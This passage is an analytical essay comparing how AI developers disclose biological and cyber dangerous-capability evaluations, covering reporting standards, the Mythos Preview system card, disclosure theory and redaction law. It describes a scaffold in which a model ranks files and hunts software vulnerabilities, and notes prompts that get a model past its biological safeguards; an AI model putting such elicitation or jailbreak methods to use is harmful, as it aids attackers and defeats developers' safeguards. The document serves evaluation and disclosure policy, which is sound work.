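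STREAM measures the quality of reporting, so a developer could score well with a clear account of a poor test. A developer that leaves out a hazardous detail can still meet the relevant criterion with a third-party attestation. McCaslin and colleagues think extending the standard to cyber would be fairly straightforward, since many of the same considerations apply.

### How three reports measured up

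*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. These reports were among the most detailed that any developer had published at the time, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was.

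The three researchers marked each relevant criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied for every benchmark in a report. Two of them usually scored a benchmark independently, and then all three met to settle disagreements. For lack of time, only one researcher did the initial scoring of the Gemini report. They sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections. All three had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could score some criteria differently. The developers had published their reports before STREAM existed, so a low score does not mean that they ignored it.

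Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and 8 of those were met fully. No single test met that many. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 relevant criteria at least partly, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of these criteria, which call for an example question, a full account of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. The lack of an example question is striking because all three companies belong to the Forum, which had recommended publishing a redacted example in March 2025, before any of these reports came out. OpenAI had also published a partly redacted question in 2024, so redaction was feasible.

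Some missing details would have changed how readers understood the results. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, using a version with one correct choice per question. Its predecessor, o1, had the same score. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The apparent lack of progress may therefore have come from the easier format. OpenAI did disclose the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, but readers of the report would have had little reason to suspect a difference between the models.

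The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is rough for one test because the experts took a harder version than the model did.

Biosecurity does not explain all of these gaps. The human scores for the Gemini comparison were already public, and Reed and colleagues note that developers could fill many of the gaps by summarising a benchmark's original paper. However, a developer might reasonably worry that sharing example questions or elicitation details would help an attacker, and elicitation methods may also have commercial value. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer left something out for safety, for commercial reasons or because nobody thought to include it.

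### Biology in the Mythos Preview card

The study looked only at chemical and biological benchmarks, so it can't show whether developers report cyber tests differently. Claude Mythos Preview allows a better comparison because Anthropic tested it in both fields. Anthropic published the model's *System Card* (2026) on 7 April 2026, alongside a long technical post on its cyber capabilities. The company had decided not to release the model generally, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had given a limited number of partners access for defensive use.

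The card has about thirteen pages on chemical and biological evaluations and seven on cyber. The biological chapter describes the design of its tests in some detail. In one exercise, more than a dozen experts probed the model on developing a catastrophic weapon and rated how much it helped them from 0 to 4. Anthropic published the whole scale, on which a 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and a 4 means it offers insights that few experts could provide. The median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic also stated that it would have been more worried if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given a 4.

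A second exercise tested whether the model helped biologists with doctorates, but no weapons background, write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. They had up to 16 hours. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 critical points, and failing any of these would have ruined the procedure. The 12 participants with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. It also reported that the internet-only control group had just six people, and warned of a large gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

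A reader can learn a good deal about who took part, how long they had and what the graders counted, but almost nothing about the content of the work. Anthropic identifies the virus only by its broad group and prints no question, prompt, answer or passage from a protocol. In another trial, ten biologists planned catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. Anthropic reports that no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed, but does not say what any plan involved. The closest thing to an example is one expert's remark that the model had suggested technical solutions that would guarantee failure.

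The chapter's human comparisons are a strength. On a multimodal version of the virology test, the model scored 0.574, while experts averaged 0.221. For a task on designing RNA sequences, the company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished data and the scores of 57 people from the US job market for machine learning in biology. The model's average score was in the top quarter of that group, but it did not beat the best person.

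Anthropic also disclosed some of the tests it dropped. These were evaluations that an older model had already mastered, one set of questions that expert red-teaming had replaced, and one set whose tasks and scoring Anthropic no longer trusted. But the chapter doesn't mark where Anthropic withheld hazardous material from the tests it did report. It also lacks example questions and a full account of elicitation, two gaps that Reed and colleagues had found a year earlier, in 2025.

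### Cyber in the card and the red-team post

The cyber chapter is shorter and in some respects less informative. It gives the model's results on two established benchmarks. On Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag exercises, Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges Anthropic used, in all ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software from a brief description, it scored 0.83 on 1,507 tasks, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6. Almost all the comparisons are with other Claude models. The only comparison with humans is an estimate that an expert would need more than ten hours for one simulated attack on a company network, which the model completed for outside testers.

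The biological chapter has better baselines by STREAM's standards, but the cyber chapter shows more clearly what the model had to do. The clearest example is a test based on Firefox 147. Anthropic gave the model crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in that version of the browser and asked it to turn one into an attack that could copy a secret file. The model had five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash and got half marks for partial control. Anthropic explained that the test environment lacked some of Firefox's normal defences. It also reported that nearly every successful attempt used the same two bugs, and it ran the test again with those bugs removed. Anthropic could publish all this because Mozilla had fixed the flaws in Firefox 148.

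Most of the detail is in the accompanying post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a setup simple enough for others to imitate. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked the model, in roughly these words, to find a security vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain an interesting bug, and separate copies then searched the most promising ones. A final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important. The post also reports that a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw.

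Carlini and colleagues explain that flaw step by step, including the arithmetic error that lets an attacker crash the machine. They do the same for a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD, another operating system. They also explain two complex attacks that the model built from known flaws in Linux. They judged that publishing these attacks added no risk, because the flaws had been patched for more than a year and the attacks need a setting that most hardened machines switch off. The researchers wrote these accounts afterwards instead of publishing raw transcripts, and they admit that they may have misunderstood some details of the Linux attacks. The accounts still show far more of what the model did than anything in the biological chapter.

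The post is also much clearer about what it leaves out. Most of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues described many of them only in general terms, without naming the software. For some of these, they published a total of 15 hash commitments to reports and working attacks. They promised to release the documents once disclosure was complete, and no later than 135 days after telling the software's maker about the flaw.

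The hashes do not prove what the documents contain, and Carlini and colleagues point out that a hashed file could even be empty. Until they publish the documents, readers have to trust Anthropic about the contents. As other evidence, they report that outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. But Anthropic hired the contractors, and the reports they reviewed are not public either.

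The public examples understate what the model can do. Carlini and colleagues say they could describe only the simplest attacks on previously unknown flaws, because the harder ones relied on flaws that nobody had fixed. However, the post was meant to persuade the software industry to prepare for such models, so readers also have some reason to watch for exaggeration. Anthropic had a motive to make the cyber evidence vivid that it did not have for biology, which may explain some of the contrast between the two documents.

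With those qualifications, the main difference is that for cyber, Anthropic published worked examples of fixed flaws and a timetable for disclosing many of the others. It published scores, scales and the design of its trials for biology, but kept the substance private and set no date for releasing it.

Later Anthropic cards show a similar difference between the two domains, at least in their summaries. In the card that covers Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes that the model can help people make known chemical or biological weapons but does not cross its threshold for novel ones, and adds that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. By contrast, the summary of cyber results in the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 names the tests on which the model did well, which still include Firefox 147.

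### Do other organisations report in the same way?

OpenAI's o3 report supports the biological half of the pattern, so that half may not just reflect one company's habits. The report gave less detail about the test closer to weapons. According to the October 2025 study, it met 11 of 20 relevant criteria for OpenAI's adaptation of ProtocolQA, an existing test of ordinary laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biorisk questions that OpenAI developed with the firm Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI did clearly explain how it had changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open answers.

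On the cyber side, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, runs simulated networks called cyber ranges. In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum told a US House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved one of the institute's complex ranges and had the highest success rate per token (the unit of text a model processes) across various autonomous tasks. The institute can publish such results safely because it built the network itself.

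Cyber tests can be as private as those in biology, even when their results are easier to discuss. The outside testers who tried Mythos Preview used some private cyber ranges, which Anthropic described only in outline. These ranges contained common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, and the model had to link several attacks together to reach a goal such as stealing data. Anthropic also reported that the model failed on a range that simulated industrial equipment, which is useful to readers because it shows a limit as well as a success.

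### Which tests are public

Anyone can look at the tasks in Cybench and CyberGym, run them on another model and check whether a developer's claim is plausible. Cybench took its 40 challenges from four hacking competitions, and CyberGym is built from flaws that people had already found in open-source projects. Anthropic's own tests also use public software. One runs models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they cause on a five-step scale.

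Biology also has public benchmarks, but they mostly measure ordinary laboratory skills or general knowledge related to weapons. They include LAB-Bench, which Laurent and colleagues have since replaced, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions that Google DeepMind used for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Evaluators tend to withhold the tests that come closest to the threat. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 included an evaluation with a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps for turning a pathogen into one. Reed and colleagues complained that readers couldn't tell whether these questions required the model to recall facts, make plans or give precise technical answers. Other examples are OpenAI's test based on non-public protocols and the bacterial biothreat prompts that were awaiting a hazard review.

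Besides the risk of misuse, a reason to keep a test private is that a model may have seen the answers during training if the questions are online. This is a problem in both fields. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to attack known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to guides others had already published. Dyno's unpublished sequences avoid this problem in biology.

Public cyber tests are also becoming less useful for the strongest models. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative because Mythos Preview solves every challenge it was given, and is unsure whether to keep reporting such tests. Carlini and colleagues moved on to searching real software for unknown flaws, partly because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has found. That is a better test, but they have to withhold the most impressive results until someone fixes the software. If other developers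 do the same, cyber reports will depend less on tests that anyone can repeat and more on evidence that is published months later.

### What the law lets developers remove

Each of the two main sets of legal rules applies the same redaction standard to biology and cyber. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. They send a full model report to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, along with anything that would make their safety or security measures less effective. This rule applies to chemical and biological weapons as well as cyberattacks, all of which the code lists among the risks developers must assess.

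California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They can redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The law has no separate rule for biology. If developers redact anything, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

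These rules are so general that developers decide for themselves how much to publish in each field. The red-team post already comes close to meeting SB 53's requirements for redactions, since Carlini and colleagues repeatedly say what they left out and why. How the duty applies to biological tests is less clear. A developer has to explain a passage it removes from a document, but it probably doesn't have to explain why it never included an example question.

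## The case for separate norms in the two domains

The legal rules treat biology and cyber alike, but there is a serious argument that developers should not. On this view, disclosure tends to help defenders in cyber and attackers in biology, so developers should report cyber evaluations openly, or at least once any flaws have patches, and reveal much less about biological ones.

### Biology has no vendor

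Jeff Kaufman (2023), in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, makes this argument as a software engineer who had spent about a year in biosecurity. He lists habits he admires in computer security but would not want in biology. People who find software flaws write detailed blog posts that teach others how to find more. They routinely attack new systems and publish tools that automate the search. If someone tells them they don't need to know something, they try to work it out anyway.

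Kaufman traces the difference to what happens after people learn of a flaw. A software company can fix its product, and disclosure has helped establish that it should do so promptly. Other programmers can avoid the same mistake, and users usually have fairly cheap ways to protect themselves. In biology, there is no vendor to issue a fix. Fixing one danger can take years, a general fix may be impossible, and other protections could be extremely expensive.

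To show why security researchers' habits don't transfer to biology, Kaufman imagines a world in which computer security never developed and the famous worms never happened. A few people worked out how to attack a database by typing commands into a web form, but they kept it to themselves. Society kept automating, and its driverless cars and robot surgeons are now only as secure as an email program from the early internet. The people who wrote the software have moved on, and nobody remembers how it works. A determined person could cause immense destruction, but everyone with the skill would rather do other things. Kaufman thinks it would go badly if modern security researchers brought their habits to that world. If they published flaws after 90 days, for example, nobody would be ready to repair them.

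Kaufman's scenario is hard to believe as history, because software flaws are worth money and someone would have exploited them long before the robot surgeons arrived. But this objection partly supports Kaufman's argument. Constant attacks forced software makers to get good at fixing flaws, while biological attacks have been too rare to put the same pressure on anyone.

The thought experiment mainly supports finding the worst flaws quietly and telling those who can help, since people in such a world would still need to find the flaws to repair them. It doesn't show that silence would keep that world safe for long. The world's safety depends on skilled people having no wish to do harm, and an AI model that gave others the same skill would remove that protection. Defenders would then need to know about the model.

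### Who gains from a publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a more systematic account. It argues that whether publishing research with harmful uses increases or reduces harm on balance depends on how much the publication helps attackers compared with how much it helps defenders.

The first consideration about attackers is whether they would have the knowledge even without publication. Those with enough skill and money might discover it themselves, and others might get it from them. If so, publication does little extra damage.

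The next consideration is whether attackers can use the knowledge. They have to come across the publication, understand it, and obtain whatever else they need, which might be nothing or might be a laboratory, rare materials and years of training. Some defensive knowledge is easy to turn into a method of attack. For example, knowing how a detection system is designed can help people avoid detection.

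Publication helps people of middling ability most, because the least capable can't apply what they read and the most capable could have found it out for themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between a "Goldilocks zone", and its width depends on what the researchers publish. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even very capable attackers gain from reading about it. If the publication includes working attack code, people with hardly any skill gain too. Within a single publication, a new insight therefore matters most to skilled people who couldn't quite have reached it, while code matters more to those who couldn't have written it from a description.

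Shevlane and Dafoe deduce this and offer no data on real attackers. But it fits al-Qaeda's failed anthrax programme, since the group seems to have lacked the skill to use the research it had read.

Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. A warning is most valuable when it identifies one of a system's many hidden weaknesses. If there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, defenders probably know about it already.

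A warning helps only if someone acts on it, so Shevlane and Dafoe consider how many people or organisations would work on a solution. They also consider whether an effective solution is possible, since a weakness may come from a superficial mistake or from the system's basic design, and some attacks may overwhelm any defence. Finally, they consider how hard it would be to spread the solution. A company can fix its own website centrally, but a change that millions of people must make themselves will be slower, especially if they have to replace hardware or change how they deal with each other.

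Most of these factors favour disclosing software flaws, at least after the maker has had time to prepare a patch. A patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and may install automatically. Software flaws are also in constant supply, and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery, so attackers may well find the same flaw themselves. With pathogens, by contrast, defenders may have no way to use a publication to protect people. HIV, for example, still has no vaccine.

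Other examples suggest that the explanation has little to do with biology itself. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only simple and complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. He had followed the customs of computer security in a field where nobody could send out a patch. Instructions for enriching uranium are even more one-sided, because they help people build weapons but don't help anyone defend against them.

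### When attackers can keep trying

Peter Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, approached the same problem by asking when secrecy works. Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's privacy adviser, noticed that programmers often say there is no security through obscurity, while armies keep the locations of their booby traps secret.

Swire starts his explanation with the example of a pit covered by leaves. It may well catch the first intruder who comes down the path, but anyone who gets past it will step around it next time and can tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack and badly when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn, all of which hackers can do very easily. He adds that a company can't tell millions of users how to repair a flaw without attackers hearing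 about it too.

He developed this into a model, published in 2004. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, it has two variables: how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Open-source software is his example of disclosure that helps defenders a lot and attackers very little. Military secrets are the reverse. If disclosure greatly helps both, the holder has a reason to share the information selectively. If it does little for either, the information can stay in the public domain.

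On this model, a patched software flaw is close to the open-source case, while a dangerous biological finding calls for secrecy or selective sharing. Trying to make a biological weapon is slow, expensive and dangerous to the person doing it, and people who fail have good reason not to tell anyone. Some defenders, such as the companies that screen DNA orders, are few enough to contact privately. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, disclosure helps defenders more when there are many scattered users and no way to reach only the friendly ones.

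Swire's model depends on estimates that are hard to make. The security specialist Adam Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that nobody can easily judge how much attackers learn from each attack, and that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. Swire replied that making this judgment was often hard. It must be harder in biology, where there have been few attacks to learn from. AI could also make the estimates outdated, because an AI system that explains why an experiment failed would let an attacker learn more from each attempt.

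*Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), argues that security experts also keep secrets, but choose ones they can change. A user can replace a stolen encryption key, whereas a navy that can't change a troopship's route has to keep it secret. By that standard, a dangerous biological fact is a very bad secret to rely on, because nobody can change it after a leak. This is a good reason to build other defences, but until they exist, biosecurity is in much the same position as the navy and has to rely on secrecy.

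### A software flaw and a biological finding compared

Two invented cases show how Shevlane and Dafoe's factors combine. In the first, an AI model under evaluation finds a flaw in a popular program for opening compressed files. The flaw lets an attacker take over the computer of anyone who opens a malicious file. In the second, a model under evaluation finds a way to make a dangerous pathogen resistant to its only treatment. In both cases, the evaluators have to decide whether to publish the details. The table applies the factors to each case.

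| Factor | Software flaw | Biological finding |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Quite possibly, since others are searching the same program | Probably not, apart from a few state laboratories |
| Can attackers use it? | Yes, with moderate skill, or very little if the report includes attack code | Only if they have a laboratory, materials and experience |
| Would defenders have it anyway? | No, the maker is unaware of it | Only in part, since they know treatments can fail but not about this change |
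| Can defenders use it? | Yes, the maker can start work the same day | A few specialist laboratories can, but hospitals can't |
| Who will work on a solution? | The maker, and researchers looking for similar flaws | Possibly nobody, since it depends on funding |
| Does a solution exist? | Yes, a small change to the code | Not yet, and perhaps never |
| What does it cost to spread? | Very little, since most copies update themselves | A great deal, since someone has to test, make and deliver a new drug |
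| How much harm is possible? | Serious, but mostly repairable | Many deaths |

The software flaw suits ordinary coordinated disclosure, because there is little left to attack once most copies have been updated. The biological finding would give a capable attacker something new that most defenders couldn't counter, so the evaluators should keep the details from the public and share them with the few laboratories that could work on a treatment.

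Far fewer people could use the biological finding, which is a reason to worry less about publishing it. But changing the other facts one at a time suggests that this matters less than whether a solution exists and how hard it is to distribute. If hospitals already had a second drug that worked against the altered pathogen, publication would mainly tell doctors when to use it, and most of the argument for secrecy would disappear. If the software flaw were in chips that nobody could update and that were inside millions of machines, the evaluators would have to be much more cautious.

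For the biological finding, it also matters a great deal whether attackers already have the knowledge. If every attacker who could use it already had it, secrecy would only keep it from defenders. For the software flaw, what attackers already know mostly affects how quickly the maker has to act. Shevlane and Dafoe treat the amount of possible harm as magnifying the effect of disclosure, whether good or bad, so it doesn't by itself favour disclosure or secrecy.

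These two cases are near opposite extremes, and some real biological findings do have a vendor who can fix them. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (Millett, 2024) discusses flaws in the tools that check DNA orders. Developers maintain those tools and can patch them, so the mistakes it lists would be familiar to software researchers, such as publishing a flaw without a patch or giving the developer an impossible deadline. The same reasoning applies to a prompt that gets an AI model to ignore its biological safeguards. Attackers can easily try many prompts and share the ones that work, but the developer can change the model. A better version of the position would classify findings by whether anyone can fix them, and use the field only as a rough guide.

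The benefit of disclosure to software defenders is also in some doubt. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for evidence that finding and patching flaws substantially improves software and did not find it. He couldn't rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate. If the supply of flaws is nearly endless, attackers can move on to another after each patch. Users are still better off without a flaw that attackers know about, but disclosing and patching it may not make the program much safer overall.

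### When the publication is a test score

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about research findings, and both cases in the table are specific findings. The argument is much weaker for capability results, which are mostly what model reports contain.

Suppose a report states that a model correctly answered 70% of a private set of questions about pathogens. Nobody can build a weapon from that score. It is at most an attention hazard, and only if an attacker can access the model and bypass its safeguards. Defenders can't use the score to make a vaccine, but they can act on it as a warning without seeing the questions.

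Like a biological score, a cyber score is useful mainly as a warning. Software makers can't learn what to fix from a success rate on hacking tasks, so the usual argument for disclosure, that it produces patches, doesn't apply. The two cases still differ somewhat, because software makers can use a model that finds flaws to check their own products, while health agencies can't use a model that modifies pathogens to protect people as directly. But this difference is much smaller than the one between a flaw with a patch and a pathogen with no treatment.

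A model could also extend the benefits of published knowledge to people below the Goldilocks zone by explaining steps they couldn't follow in a paper. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this effect for laboratory work with models from mid-2025. If later models do have it, most of the danger will come from releasing them, and publishing their evaluation scores will only help people choose which model to use.

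There is a better case for limiting disclosure of how evaluators got the score. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an "area of mutual interest", but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The warning covers dangerous capabilities in general, including cyber, so it doesn't support a rule for biology alone.

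Test questions raise a similar problem, because someone could use dangerous questions to train a model to answer them. Developers can withhold the questions and still publish the results. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from Meta, sorts its biological evaluations into public tests, private tests of skills with both harmless and harmful uses, and private tests of work that leads directly to harmful agents or stand-ins for them. It gives an overview of what Meta tested in each group without releasing the private tests.

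Shevlane and Dafoe's framework also leaves out one of the main purposes of a model report, which is to let outsiders see what laboratories are doing and hold them to account. The framework covers only the effects of publication on misuse, though Shevlane and Dafoe mention this benefit and accept that benefits outside the framework could outweigh the harm to security. A biological score that slightly helped attackers might therefore still be worth publishing.

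### If someone else will publish anyway

People who want to publish something risky often argue that somebody else will soon publish it anyway. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that an attacker could easily do the same, and that holding back was therefore futile.

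Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to leave this argument out of the decision and to ask what they would want the whole field to do. The advice makes sense because if each of ten laboratories expects another to publish, all ten can justify publishing, even if they would all prefer that nobody did.

Shevlane and Dafoe advise leaving out only publication by other researchers, whom a norm might influence. They still count the chance that attackers will discover something for themselves, presumably because a norm among researchers can't prevent that.

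Withholding details protects almost nobody if a developer outside every industry agreement is certain to release them next week. Following a norm against disclosure anyway might help to establish it, but only if other developers notice and do the same. That is more likely when there are few developers and they already discuss such matters, as members of the Frontier Model Forum do. A shared norm could therefore work for the most sensitive biological tests, which few groups can run. It would do little to keep a released model's scores on public benchmarks secret, because anyone with the model can run the tests.

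Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend judging a paper by the methods that could grow out of it. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, one objection was that its text was too hard to direct to be useful for propaganda, but later research began to solve that problem. Similarly, a detail from a biological evaluation may be harmless only because current models are bad at practical laboratory work. Developers should be reluctant to publish it on that basis, since they can't withdraw it when models improve.

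### What carries over from software security to AI

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper mainly to warn AI researchers against simply adopting conclusions from software security. OpenAI had called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure. Supporters of openness also borrowed from software security. Grover's developers, who built the model to write fake news so that others could study the threat, argued that attackers could easily build their own and that defenders needed to understand the attack.

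These are good arguments when someone can patch the flaw, but misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The trick worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that a software update can't remove.

Detecting AI-generated material is only a partial answer, because attackers can adapt to the detector. Grover's developers found that after they removed the articles their detector could catch, the rest were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant share of cases, and more often than disclosure does in computer security.

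That warning is a problem for anyone who wants all cyber evaluations to be open. An evaluation might test whether a model can write emails that trick employees into giving away their passwords. This is a standard concern in cybersecurity, but a software patch can't stop employees from being deceived. Evaluators who found an unusually effective method would have some of the same reasons to withhold it as for a biological finding.

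Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in 2020, and their main examples were models that imitate human speech and writing. Models such as Mythos Preview find flaws in real programs, so the comparison with software security is now much closer. OpenBSD's maintainers can patch a bug that a model reports as they would any other. Software security's rules are therefore a good guide to when evaluators should publish that bug. They are less helpful for deciding how much evaluators should reveal about how they got the model to find it, because the same method could turn up many more bugs that nobody has patched.

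## The case for reporting biological evaluations more openly

People who want more openness about biological evaluations are mostly asking for details that developers can publish without revealing dangerous protocols, such as how many questions a test had, who marked the answers and what score the developer would have considered alarming. They think developers withhold a lot of information that wouldn't help an attacker, and that this leaves outsiders unable to check safety claims.

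### What secrecy costs

A low score on a private test may reflect weak elicitation, safeguards that refused the questions, or a grader that marked right answers wrong, and readers who can't see the method can't tell which. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, finds that developers report chemical and biological results in varying detail or withhold them entirely. It also says it is unclear whether these evaluations overstate or understate the risk, partly because they test single tools when a real project might combine several.

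Governments can therefore err in either direction, which is why McCaslin and colleagues want them to have the evidence behind a developer's conclusion. Experts already disagree about which error is more likely. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that some safety assessments create a false sense of security because they treat tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn at the bench, as a barrier to weapons. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The novices' poor results in the trial by Hong and colleagues suggest that practical skill is a barrier. The explosives case may not apply to viruses, and the trial was too small to settle much. A government would want to know what each developer had assumed about practical skill, and it can find out only if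 the developer describes the test.

When developers keep their evaluations secret, each also has to discover the same mistakes for itself. McCaslin and colleagues list several that are easy to make. A marking scheme that accepts only one unit of measurement can mark correct answers wrong, and an AI model used as a grader may favour answers from its own family of models. Developers often remove a model's safeguards before testing, to see what an attacker could get from it. But in two tests that OpenAI published, the version with safeguards scored higher, which suggests that removing them can damage a model. Other developers can learn from this because OpenAI reported both scores.

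OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their safety work as a science, and model reports often look like scientific papers. McCaslin and colleagues reply that scientists earn trust by giving enough detail for others to find their mistakes, and that model reports often lack this detail. Medicine and machine learning had similar problems with reporting and adopted checklists. The comparison with science is limited, because even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat a test on a private version of a model. Developers also write these reports quickly to meet release dates, which probably explains some omissions.

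The other historical argument comes from industries that hid evidence. Besides Merck and Vioxx, McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and tobacco companies, which promoted their products for decades with flawed research. Asbestos and energy companies called their products harmless despite contrary internal research. These cases are a good reason not to rely on a seller's word, though they are not evidence that any AI developer has done the same. Fuller reports might not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, since the company could have described its rigged test in detail. Researchers discovered it by driving the cars on real roads with their own instruments. The history supports outside testing at least as much as longer model reports.

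When developers publish their methods, outsiders have made useful criticisms. Reed and colleagues could identify what three reports lacked because those reports contained so much else. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test behind that decision dated from a May 2026 model report, several months earlier. They urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run larger studies with people and commission independent risk assessments.

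Outsiders learn about some problems only if the developer volunteers the information. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in a 2026 risk report that its filters against biological weapons had not covered its human feedback platforms for eleven months. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outsiders had no practical way to discover this gap.

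### How review drifts towards caution

The way people review a document can also lead to secrecy that nobody intended. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, described an example at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). Twist and Microsoft had drafted a report on early work behind the Paraphrase Project, which showed that AI tools could alter proteins enough to get past some screening software. They published the report only after extensive discussion of the risks.

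Diggans noticed that the reviewers' opinions varied widely with their personal tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have outsized influence, because the authors removed information until every reviewer was satisfied.

Giving more reviewers a veto can greatly increase the chance that a harmless passage is cut. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of objecting to it. The passage stays in 90% of the time with one reviewer, but only about 35% of the time with ten. Real reviewers talk to each other, so their objections aren't independent, but an additional reviewer with a veto still can't restore a passage that another has cut.

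A veto is useful when several laboratories hold the same finding and any of them can publish it. The least cautious laboratory then decides for all of them, and strict review inside each one partly offsets that. This benefit is much smaller for a private evaluation, because few people outside the developer could publish it.

Reviewers of biological work also find it hard to settle disagreements about risk. Diggans pointed out that nobody can make the altered proteins in a laboratory to see whether they would be excellent weapons, whereas someone who doubts a report of a software flaw can usually run the attack on a test machine. Twist had started with a standard cybersecurity framework for rating vulnerabilities, which helped but didn't cover the risks specific to biology. Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards and formal norms about which ones are significant, so that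 reviewers would have to defend their objections in terms others could assess.

Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that builds AI models of proteins, however, told the National Academies workshop that the experts his company consulted had agreed fairly easily. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks instead of imagined ones. EvolutionaryScale had also left millions of viral sequences out of the data for one of its models, so the reviewers may have had less to worry about, and their agreement doesn't guarantee that they were right.

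Even so, a developer could easily ask each reviewer to say who could use a passage and for what. The RAND framework, *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, also has an independent review entity weigh benefits as well as risks, which could stop one person's unease from deciding the outcome. Diggans was describing a research paper, and developers may review their model reports differently, but any process that requires everyone's approval will have the same bias.

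### What biosecurity experts think

Biosecurity specialists disagree about how much secrecy their field needs. *Anonymous answers*, published by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, collects the views of eleven of them, who spoke anonymously.

Several experts thought the field was too secretive. When one of them entered biosecurity, even defining the problem was surprisingly hard because nobody would spell it out. Another was usually unimpressed by the secrets people shared, and thought a few people had used worries about information hazards to gain great influence. This expert didn't trust those people on work that others couldn't judge, having seen them make too many mistakes in their more open work.

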